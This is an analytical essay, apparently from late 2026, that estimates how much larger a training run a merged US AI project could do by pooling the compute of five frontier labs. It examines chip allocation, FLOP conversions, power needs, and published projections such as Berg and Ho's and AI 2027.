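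Inference also uses a smaller share of a chip's peak speed than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Compared with the middle of their range for ordinary training, the same number of FLOP takes about 2.3 times as much chip time under the main-text assumption and about 7 times as much under the appendix's. The chip time needed for a final run that includes a lot of reinforcement learning is therefore quite uncertain.

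This overlap would help a merged project. Chips that serve customers are already set up to run large models, so the project could switch them to generating attempts more easily than to the earlier stage of training, which needs thousands of chips working in sync.

### Pressure from customers

Customers want more inference than the industry can supply. In a commentary summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold. At those rates, demand would nearly triple relative to supply in a year. But supply and demand are hard to compare directly, and higher prices or usage limits would presumably hold demand back before the gap got that wide.

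Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) similarly concluded that the hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 would not buy enough compute to meet demand, even at a projected total of nearly $700 billion. It expected part of that money to go to leases and power for later years.

According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute spending in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, bought at higher prices. A lab this short of compute has a strong reason to use any spare chips to serve customers. The prospectus figures suggest that Anthropic protected its research in the first half of the year, but they don't cover the third quarter.

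### What a merged project could free

As in the hypothetical example of five labs, the pooling ratio stays the same if every lab trains with the same fraction of its fleet. Call that fraction f:

(f × C1 + f × C2 + … + f × Cn) ÷ (f × the largest of C1 … Cn) = pooling ratio

The f cancels out, so the pool's final runs would have 3.5 times the compute of OpenAI's.

The 3.5 figure already includes the saving from ending duplicate final runs. Five labs that each train their own flagship model could instead train one together, and the figure comes from adding up the chips from those five runs. Counting the saved runs as a further gain would count them twice.

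To go beyond 3.5, a project has to devote a larger fraction of its chips to the final run. The table applies OpenAI's estimated 2025 split to all five labs, which puts final runs at 4.8% of the total. Because that fraction is so small, modest cuts to other uses can make the final run much larger.

| Use | OpenAI alone (million H100e) | Five labs pooled (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 0.87 | 3.06 |
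| Experiments and other R&D | 0.79 | 2.77 |
| Final training runs | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Ten times OpenAI's usual allocation for final runs is about 0.84 million H100e. The pool already has 0.29 million, so it would need another 0.54 million. That could come from cutting the compute used for experiments by a fifth, or the compute used to serve customers by slightly less than a fifth.

OpenAI could make the same cuts without merging. Cutting its own experiments by a fifth would nearly triple its allocation for final runs, to about 0.24 million H100e, which would shrink the project's lead back to a factor of 3.5. A merger has an advantage here only if its cuts do less damage than OpenAI's would.

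Duplicate experiments are the best candidate for compute savings. Rival labs keep their results secret, so they must often test the same ideas, and a merged project could test each idea once. A single lab can't save compute this way. How much the labs' experiments overlap is unknown, and the indirect evidence is weak. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip some experiments, which should leave more of their R&D budget for final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Frontier labs also have many plausible research directions to explore, so some apparent duplication may be useful variety.

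Even a perfect merger of the labs' research programs might not free many chips if a larger final run needs larger experiments. OpenAI's split implies more than nine times as much compute for experiments and other R&D as for final runs. If a run ten times larger needed ten times the experiments, those alone would take 7.9 million H100e, more than the five labs had for all purposes. If the experiments didn't have to grow, the project could keep a research program the size of OpenAI's, serve every customer and still have about 2.3 million H100e for final runs, 27 times OpenAI's allocation. The actual amount is surely between these extremes, and Berg and Ho's point about preliminary runs is a reason to doubt that experiments could stay the same size.

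A lab can finish its experiments first and then use most of its research chips for the final training run for a few months. Duplicated experiments make little difference then, because neither the lab nor the project is running many.

An episode at OpenAI shows how quickly researchers can move chips. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of those GPUs beforehand.

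Researchers evidently reassigned most of the chips within days, but only between similar jobs within one company. They also found other uses for the chips almost immediately, so a project that freed compute would have to reserve it for the large run.

Moving work between companies would be harder. Anthropic has software that assigns jobs to Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs across several clouds, and Forlini reports it took years of investment to build. A merged project would have this software, but the other labs' code would have to be adapted to it or keep running separately.

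### The cost of turning customers away

Serving customers is the largest single use of compute that a project could stop without directly harming its research. The labs' totals already exclude compute used by Google's cloud tenants and Meta's recommenders, so "customers" here means only customers of the labs' own models.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that moving compute from customers to research would be expensive. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $16.3 billion from customers who used at most $2.4 billion of compute, so it would lose at least about $7 in revenue for each dollar of compute it moved. Moving all of it would free at most about a quarter of Anthropic's compute for research and eliminate nearly all of the income that pays for the rest.

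Anthropic's bills would continue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. A government that wanted the chips for training would have to take over Anthropic's payments, which come to nearly $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

Contracts with customers are a smaller obstacle than the lost revenue. About 80% of Anthropic's income comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many can leave with little or no notice. Some have committed to fixed minimum amounts in return for discounts. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, slightly less than its revenue for that quarter. A project that cut off those customers would have to compensate them or rely on a law that released it from the contracts.

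Even then, a project without authority over the cloud companies could not reassign the inference chips those companies use to host the labs' models.

### The pooling ratio for R&D compute

If the project instead keeps serving customers and merges only the labs' R&D compute, the ratio depends on the share of its compute each lab uses for R&D. The estimate uses 50% for OpenAI, based on Epoch AI's 2025 split, and 60% for Anthropic, to represent "most". It uses 55% for DeepMind, which gives it about as much R&D compute as OpenAI, in line with the two companies' similar research spending. For Meta's lab and SpaceXAI it uses 80%, on the guess that they had fewer customers to serve for their size.

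| Lab | Total compute (million H100e) | Assumed R&D share | R&D compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 50% | 0.872 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 55% | 0.871 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 60% | 0.714 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 80% | 0.797 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 80% | 0.492 |
| Total | 6.127 | 61% | 3.746 |

3.746 ÷ 0.872 ≈ 4.3

The ratio is higher than 3.5 because OpenAI, which has the largest fleet, also uses the largest share of its compute to serve customers. The labs are therefore more equal in R&D compute than in total compute.

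The ratio depends most on DeepMind's R&D share. If DeepMind used 75% of its compute for R&D, it would have 1.19 million H100e for research, more than any other lab, and the ratio would fall to 3.4. Lowering the shares of Meta's lab and SpaceXAI to 50% gives a ratio of 3.7. Raising Anthropic's share to 73%, the lower limit that its 2026 accounts suggest, gives 4.5.

If the project stopped serving customers and used all 6.13 million H100e for research, it would have seven times OpenAI's R&D compute under the assumptions in the table. If OpenAI did the same, the project would have 3.5 times as much.

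## Converting chips into the size of a training run

The size of a training run in FLOP is, again, the number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds.

At 16-bit precision an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit rate. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, one H100 completes:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.42 × 10^21 FLOP

Multiplying this by the fleets at the end of 2025 gives the largest run each could have supported in that time:

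OpenAI: 1.743 million × 3.42 × 10^21 ≈ 6.0 × 10^27 FLOP

Five labs: 6.127 million × 3.42 × 10^21 ≈ 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP

Both totals are ceilings, since they leave no chips for customers or experiments.

Llama 3.1 405B offers a rough check on the formula because its training hardware is known. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, whose list of large models gives the run's total compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, those chips would have needed 69 days, which is a plausible length for a training run.

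### Precision, run length and utilization

The totals change a lot under other reasonable assumptions. Each row below changes only the assumptions listed in it and keeps the others from the first row.

| Assumptions | OpenAI's fleet (FLOP) | Five labs' fleets (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 40% utilization, 16-bit | 6.0 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^28 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.2 × 10^28 | 4.2 × 10^28 |
| 270 days | 1.6 × 10^28 | 5.7 × 10^28 |
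| 20% utilization | 3.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| 8-bit arithmetic and 270 days | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^29 |

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the size of the training run if the software can keep the chips equally busy. Berg and Ho assume it can, so they use the same 100 days and 40% utilization and multiply by two. If utilization fell to 20%, the run would be no larger than before the switch.

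Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that frontier runs could last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, and considers anything longer unlikely under current conditions. A long run commits a lab to the chips and methods it had at the start, so a rival that starts later with better ones can finish first. Allowing for progress in hardware and software, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, so the table stops at 270 days.

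Utilization has the least evidence of any input. Epoch AI found estimates for only 22 models, and utilization among those rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Forty percent is somewhat optimistic, above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed.

None of this affects the pooling ratio unless a comparison uses different assumptions for the project and the lab. If the project trains for 270 days at 8 bits and the lab for 100 days at 16 bits, the project's run is 19 times larger, but pooling accounts for only a factor of 3.5.

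### The largest runs so far

In mid-2026, an Epoch AI overview page still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has since overtaken it with GPT-6 Astra, which took almost 10^27 operations to train, according to Bhatia (2026), *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, a New York Times article translated by the Italian magazine Internazionale. Bhatia also puts this at more than 50 million times the 1.8 × 10^19 operations used to train GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, so the total is between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, about twice Grok 4's.

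A doubling is below the trend. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, and a year of growth at that rate would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or someone has trained a larger model whose size is not publicly known.

The second explanation is plausible because labs disclose so little. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Only one, for Inflection-2, is a total the developer published. The list gives no number for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

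Sometimes the best evidence of a training run's size is a remark about its cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI could only estimate that the run used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

When even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding each known model's true figure in turn and estimating it. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10^25, while the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. On average, the estimates were off by a factor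 of 2.2. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do much of their computation after training and may follow a different curve.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) warns that its data has a reporting lag because unannounced models are missing from it, though Epoch AI expects the largest models of any period to become public eventually.

Other labs had enough chips to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 292,000 H100 equivalents running for 100 days at 16-bit precision. That was 18% of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025, 25% of Anthropic's, 29% of Meta Superintelligence Labs' and 47% of SpaceXAI's. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the size of the largest run so far.

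### Runs compared with their developers' fleets

Dividing a training run's FLOP by 3.42 × 10^21 gives the number of H100e that could complete the run in 100 days. The table compares that number with the compute each developer had at the last year-end before the model's release.

| Model | Estimated size (FLOP) | H100e needed for 100 days | Developer's compute (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
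| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 19,000 | OpenAI, 2024: 384,000 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 44,000 | Anthropic, 2024: 209,000 | 21% |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 135,000 | xAI, 2024: 203,000 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 292,000 | OpenAI, 2025: 1.74 million | 17% |

Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. xAI had the least compute of the five labs at the end of 2024, but it did the largest training run by devoting most of its chips to Grok 3. The share may have been higher than the estimated 66%, because half of the Colossus 1 chips weren't ready until late in the year.

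By contrast, Meta's largest model on Epoch AI's list, Llama 4 Behemoth, had a preliminary training compute estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s could have done that much computation in about 15 days.

The figures in the GPT-4.5 row are probably too low. The FLOP estimate comes from benchmark scores, and OpenAI's spending suggests a larger training run. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 250 million hours, enough for 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. If GPT-4.5, the biggest of those models, used half of that compute, its share of OpenAI's fleet would be about 14%.

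For GPT-6 Astra, 17% is closer to an upper limit. The share would be half that if OpenAI trained at 8 bits. OpenAI's fleet was also growing quickly, and halfway along the path to the late-2026 scenario's 6.1 million H100e, it would have had about 3.3 million. The share would then be 9% at 16 bits or 4% at 8 bits. Using 17% of a fleet for 100 days takes under 5% of its annual capacity, in line with the estimated share of OpenAI's compute that went to final runs in 2025.

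GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI had more chips by then, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why OpenAI's runs are so small relative to its fleet. Epoch AI attributes the drop to progress in post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text. Post-training could cut training costs roughly tenfold, so a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Applying the same methods to the largest models would first have taken a lot of testing, which uses time and compute.

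Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes a similar point about Grok 4. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspect xAI lacked algorithmic improvements other labs had found through experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that a lab should be sure of its algorithms before committing to a large run. A merged project that moved chips from experiments to one enormous run could repeat xAI's result at a larger scale.

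### Separating pooling from reallocation

The size of the project's run relative to a lab's usual one is the product of two factors, provided that both runs have the same length, precision and utilization:

gain = pooling ratio × (fraction of the pool in one run ÷ fraction of the lab's fleet in one run)

The pooling ratio is about 3.5, so a tenfold gain requires the fraction to rise by a factor of about 2.9 (10 ÷ 3.5).

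Whether a run ten times larger is possible depends on the share of its fleet that the leading lab normally puts into its largest run. If that share is 5%, the larger run would take 14% of the pooled chips or 50% of the lab's own. If it is 10%, the run would take 29% of the pool or every chip the lab has. Above 10%, the lab can't do a run that large by itself, and above 35%, the pool can't either.

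Merging therefore turns a tenfold run from impossible to possible only when the lab's starting fraction is between 10% and 35%. GPT-6 Astra's fraction is 17%, within that range, if OpenAI's fleet stayed at its end-2025 size and the run used 16-bit arithmetic. On the other assumptions above, the fraction is below 10%, and OpenAI could in principle have made a tenfold run alone, though it would have had to stop most of its research and turn away most of its customers.

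The comparison changes if the size of the training run is fixed. A run with ten times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra would use 10^28 FLOP, which would take 2.9 million H100-equivalents 100 days at 16-bit precision.

| Fleet | Share needed at 16 bits | Share needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 168% | 84% |
| Five labs, end of 2025 | 48% | 24% |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 (scenario) | 48% | 24% |
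| Five labs, end of 2026 (scenario) | 14% | 7% |

The second and third rows match because, in the scenario, OpenAI alone ends 2026 with about as much compute as all five labs had a year earlier. Merging at the end of 2025 would have brought OpenAI the same increase as waiting a year. Doing both would bring a larger increase, but by the end of 2026 the usual training run will probably have grown too, and ten times its size will be more than 10^28.

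Training for longer is a third way to increase a run's total compute, and it needs no extra chips. OpenAI could have made a run 2.7 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's on the same hardware by training for 270 days instead of 100. A merged project could also train for longer, so this option doesn't add to the advantage of merging.

### Chips and sites that one run can use

The formula treats a fleet as one large computer. In practice, the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection or a slow group of chips delays the rest. The five labs' chips are spread across many data centers and come from several designers.

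The distance between clusters is the easier problem. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one cluster, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. But those runs were far smaller than 10^28 FLOP, and each used one company's systems.

Without solving that problem, a lab could still do a training run as large as the biggest single site allows. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center. With about 1.14 million H100e, it could complete 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits, about four times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. A run ten times the size of Astra's would need three sites that large at 16 bits, or two at 8 bits. SpaceX has rented part of Colossus 2 to other companies, so the whole site isn't available for one run.

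Single sites are growing quickly enough to change this. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the site could do 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, more than ten times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Lee counted separate runs done side by side, and a single run would lose some of that capacity to communication between chips. Even so, a lab with access to such a site might not need anyone else's chips for a run of that size by then.

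Differences between chips are harder to get around. Each lab's code would have to be adapted, and a run that mixes chip types has to keep processors with different speeds and memory sizes synchronized. The simplest plan would be to use only Nvidia chips. OpenAI and SpaceXAI use them almost exclusively, and about four-fifths of the chips Meta owns are Nvidia's (most of the others are AMD's). If Meta's lab has the same mix and rents only Nvidia chips, the three labs together had about 3.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, or 1.8 times OpenAI's compute.

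Adding all of Anthropic's non-Trainium compute, even though some of it is TPUs, and a quarter of DeepMind's compute raises the total to 4.2 million, or 2.4 times OpenAI's. The ratio for a run on one kind of chip is therefore between 1.8 and 2.4. Reaching tenfold with one kind of chip would require the fraction of chips used to rise by a factor of 4 to 5.5, instead of 2.9.

The TPUs and Trainium chips could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but FLOP is a poor measure of their capacity for that work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because inference speed also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Two projects with the same H100e total could therefore do quite different amounts of reinforcement learning.

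## Checking published projections of a merged US project

Berg and Ho published a detailed projection of a merged project in July 2025. In their scenario, the government starts an "AI Manhattan Project" that takes over private companies' compute and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They conclude that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. How much of that comes from pooling depends on the run chosen for comparison.

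### Two routes to 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho reach similar totals in two ways. One starts from money. The Apollo program peaked at about 0.8% of US GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. They assume three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing speed every year:

$244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 0.8 ≈ $779 billion of hardware at mid-2025 value for money

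At 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, that buys the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. Running them for 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

The other calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho multiply the company's data center revenue by the US share of the world's AI compute and write the hardware off over four years, which leaves about $99 billion of AI hardware in the country in mid-2025. Extending the sales trend adds about $230 billion a year. They convert all this into 27 million H100e and a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The run-size formula gives less:

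27 million × 3.42 × 10^21 × 2 (for 8-bit arithmetic) ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP

Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP therefore fits the chip count better than 3 × 10^29 does. The 2 × 10^29 figure is 500 times Grok 3's training run, which they put at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but only about 200 times GPT-6 Astra's.

### How much of the gain comes from pooling

Grok 3's training run would have occupied 117,000 H100e for 100 days at 16-bit precision. The increase from that run to Berg and Ho's project can be split into steps using Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024.

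| Step | H100e (million) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| From Grok 3's chips to the largest lab's whole fleet | 0.117 to 0.42 | 3.6 |
| From the largest lab's fleet to all five labs' | 0.42 to 1.46 | 3.5 |
| From the five labs' fleets to Berg and Ho's total | 1.46 to 27 | 18 |
| From 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | no change | 2 |

The factors multiply to about 460, close to the published 500. Pooling the labs contributes a factor of 3.5. The factor of 18 combines new purchases with chips that other American companies already had, since Berg and Ho count Nvidia hardware throughout the country. New purchases must contribute at least a factor of four, because even a project with every AI chip in the world at the start of 2025 would have had fewer than 7 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during that year to about 20 million.

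A different baseline gives a much smaller multiple. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027 without any merger. Berg and Ho's merged project would use ten times that, which roughly matches the tenfold claim, though they don't make this comparison themselves.

Pooling explains only part of that tenfold lead. Berg and Ho's footnote puts the gain from consolidation at four to five times, which leaves a factor of 2 to 2.5 to explain. With the measured ratio of 3.5, the remainder is 2.9. Extra money can't explain the rest, because they find that Apollo-scale spending roughly matches what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia hardware. The most likely source of the remainder is the assumption that every chip works on one run, with none left for customers or experiments.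 The lead also depends on the growth rate. At fivefold growth a year, a lab could reach 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP by itself, and the project's lead would be about five.

Berg and Ho don't show how they arrived at four to five times. The figure implies that the largest existing project had 20% to 25% of the pool. Their multiple is between the five-lab ratio and the hyperscalers' ratio, which was 6.5 times OpenAI's compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they may have had a wider pool in mind than the labs.

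Private spending has since passed the Apollo level without a national project. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that US AI investment is projected to reach nearly $600 billion in 2026, about 2.5 times Berg and Ho's annual figure. If chip sales stayed on trend and the five hyperscalers kept the same share, they owned about 30 million H100e by the end of September, more than Berg and Ho expected the whole project to have at the end of 2027.

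OpenAI alone might have half of Berg and Ho's total by then. It would have about 14 million H100e if it reaches 12 GW, in line with its own forecast, and the added power runs chips as efficient as the GB200. Ordinary purchases are therefore supplying most of the growth that Berg and Ho associated with a national effort. Pooling would still have some value, because a merged project would itself have more than 27 million H100e by then.

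### The power estimate

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, or 274 watts each. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, which is 1,275 per chip. They add 10% for cooling and other overhead, multiply by 0.4 for utilization, and assume that new hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. Their total implies an average efficiency gain of about 2.05 across the fleet:

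1,275 × 1.1 × 0.4 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 274 watts

Multiplying the power estimate by 0.4 to account for utilization is a mistake, because a chip at 40% utilization still draws most of its full power while it moves data between memory and processor. Without that multiplication, the project needs 18.5 GW.

OpenAI's disclosures support the same conclusion. Its 1.9 GW supported about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 1,120 watts each, four times Berg and Ho's figure. Chips will be more efficient by the end of 2027, so the 2025 figure is a high estimate for that date. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projects that the world's AI data centers will need 62 GW for 100 million H100e at the end of 2027.

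| Basis | Watts per H100e | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Dean's world average for the end of 2027 | 620 | 16.7 GW |
| Berg and Ho without the 0.4 | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| GB200, excluding cooling | 826 | 22 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, probably excluding cooling | 1,120 | 30 GW |

A requirement of 17 to 22 GW would be much harder to meet at a single site. Berg and Ho note that power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also consider expanding planned sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, using power from nearby plants. They estimate this would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 GW, those shares would rise to about 10% and 29%. Their $8 billion estimate for generating capacity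 would rise to $20 billion, still a small fraction of what the chips cost.

Berg and Ho chose a single site as the worst case, and a run spread over many sites would avoid much of the problem. The error also has little effect on pooling, because operating chips already have power where they are. They would lose that power supply if the project couldn't use the existing buildings. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that such a project needs new data centers with security designed in from the start. The government would then have to move the labs' chips or buy replacements, and either way find new power for them.

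### The merger in AI 2027

Dean forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e. In this forecast, the leading company's compute grows 40-fold because its share of the world total also rises about fourfold. Dean assumes for illustration that the leader is OpenAI. The figures for Google and Meta cover only their work on advanced AI.

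| Lab | Share of world compute, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% |
| Total | 21% | 65% |
| Total divided by the largest share | 3.5 | 3.25 |

These ratios are very close to those calculated from Epoch AI's newer data. The two sets of ratios are not fully independent, because Dean used some of Epoch AI's earlier estimates for the chip owners, but the 2027 shares are Dean's own forecast.

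Dean's forecast of chip numbers has held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, with about 9% of them, or 1.6 million, at the leading company. Epoch AI estimates 20 million worldwide and 1.74 million for OpenAI. Dean's forecast of training runs looks too high. It projected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, four times the size of the largest run known even now. This may be partly because Dean assumed that training runs take 40% of a leading lab's compute. Final training runs probably took about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, although Dean's category includes more than final runs. Applying the 40% to a merged fleet could overestimate its largest run several times over.

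*AI 2027* uses these shares in its story about OpenBrain, a fictional leading company. In August 2027 the White House draws up a contingency plan to take trailing companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. In one of the two endings, the President carries out a version of it that November. The government effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing US companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, as *AI 2027* describes. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%:

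50% ÷ 20% = 2.5

The United States has 70% of the world's compute in the scenario, which would give a factor of 3.5. According to a note, the gain is smaller because OpenBrain can't easily integrate the remaining 20 percentage points. Those chips are in small clusters, run critical applications, or are too hard to gather and secure.

A merger of the five labs would involve the same kind of loss. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's four main rivals would have 45% of world compute, and OpenBrain gains 30 percentage points, or two-thirds of their share. If OpenAI had absorbed two-thirds of the other labs' compute at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown 2.7-fold, instead of 3.5-fold if it had absorbed all of it.

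Even this estimate of the loss assumes that the rival companies' leaders are unusually cooperative, in that they don't sue and they accept token payments for their compute in return for a place in the new leadership.

Readers could also mistake a larger multiple in the scenario for the gain from merging. After the merger, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, the leading Chinese project (50% of the world's compute against 10%), but it already had twice as much before the merger.

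The merger mainly gives OpenBrain more capacity for research, rather than compute for one enormous training run. By June 2027, OpenBrain no longer starts giant training runs and instead does nearly continuous reinforcement learning. Dean projects that only about 20% of the leading company's compute will go to training late that year.

In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. If OpenBrain has the most compute of the three, merging them could at most triple its compute.

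### Slowdowns that could cancel the gain

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, leave open whether the speedup from combining compute would outweigh the ways a merger could slow the United States down. Their concerns about bureaucracy and lost innovation apply even if the chips combine perfectly. Competing labs try different methods, and the most successful one is probably better run than average. A single project might not be, and it would have no domestic rival to overtake it.

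They don't estimate the size of these effects, but the pooling ratio gives a rough break-even point for delay. At fourfold annual growth in training compute, a factor of 3.5 equals 11 months of growth, close to Berg and Ho's estimate of a year, and AI 2027's factor of 2.5 equals 8 months. If legal disputes, security clearances and incompatible software delayed the project longer than that, the leading lab could have reached the same scale alone by then.

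China's response could also reduce the benefit. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the Chinese government might centralize its own AI development, perhaps faster and more efficiently, in which case the American lead might stay the same or shrink. China might also try harder to steal the project's models, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A blockade would weaken Berg and Ho's projection more than it would weaken a claim about pooling, because it would interrupt the purchases behind most of their 500-fold increase, while the project would keep the chips that the labs had already installed.

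In their analysis, a larger lead could also give the United States time to slow down at a dangerous stage, though using that time might be politically harder for a project created to beat China. They tentatively conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. That objection would apply whether pooling multiplied compute by three or by ten.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

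Several recent proposals would give the government a larger role in AI, but they would have very different effects on compute. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if investors decide they have no financial value. Combining their compute at the end of 2025 would have given:

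(1.74 + 1.19) ÷ 1.74 ≈ 1.7

In the late-2026 scenario, OpenAI has 6.1 million H100e and Anthropic has 5.5 million, so their combined compute is 1.9 times OpenAI's. Because both companies rent most of their chips, the government would acquire leases and the obligation to pay for them. If the companies had failed financially, the government would need to spend public money from the first month to keep their compute.

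The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would transfer half the equity of certain AI companies to a public fund. IANS reports that the bill would also give the government voting rights and board seats, and that the Congressional Research Service expects possible constitutional challenges. The share transfer would not change who uses which chips, so it would not make any training run larger. The government could later use its votes to press for a merger, but that would be a separate decision.

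Other plans add public resources without combining the labs. OpenAI has called for secure government compute to run the strongest models for cyber defense, so that compute would be used for inference. The Genesis Mission, a federal program for scientific AI, would share government data and resources with leading AI companies, according to *White House Orders AI for Science*. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, compared its scale to the Apollo program's, but he was referring to the marshaling of federal scientific resources, which doesn't imply an Apollo-sized purchase of chips.

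*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied partnership that would pool governments' and companies' money to build new infrastructure. The paper cites the possibility of a 10^29 FLOP run by 2030, half the size of Berg and Ho's run and about two years later. A partnership that reached that scale with new data centers would need no chips from the existing labs, so its success would not be evidence about the pooling ratio.

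### A checklist for new claims

The following questions separate the effect of pooling from the other sources of growth:

- Which chips are in the pool? Five labs' compute, the hyperscalers' fleets and all the chips in the United States give different totals. Check that no rented chip appears under both its owner and its user.
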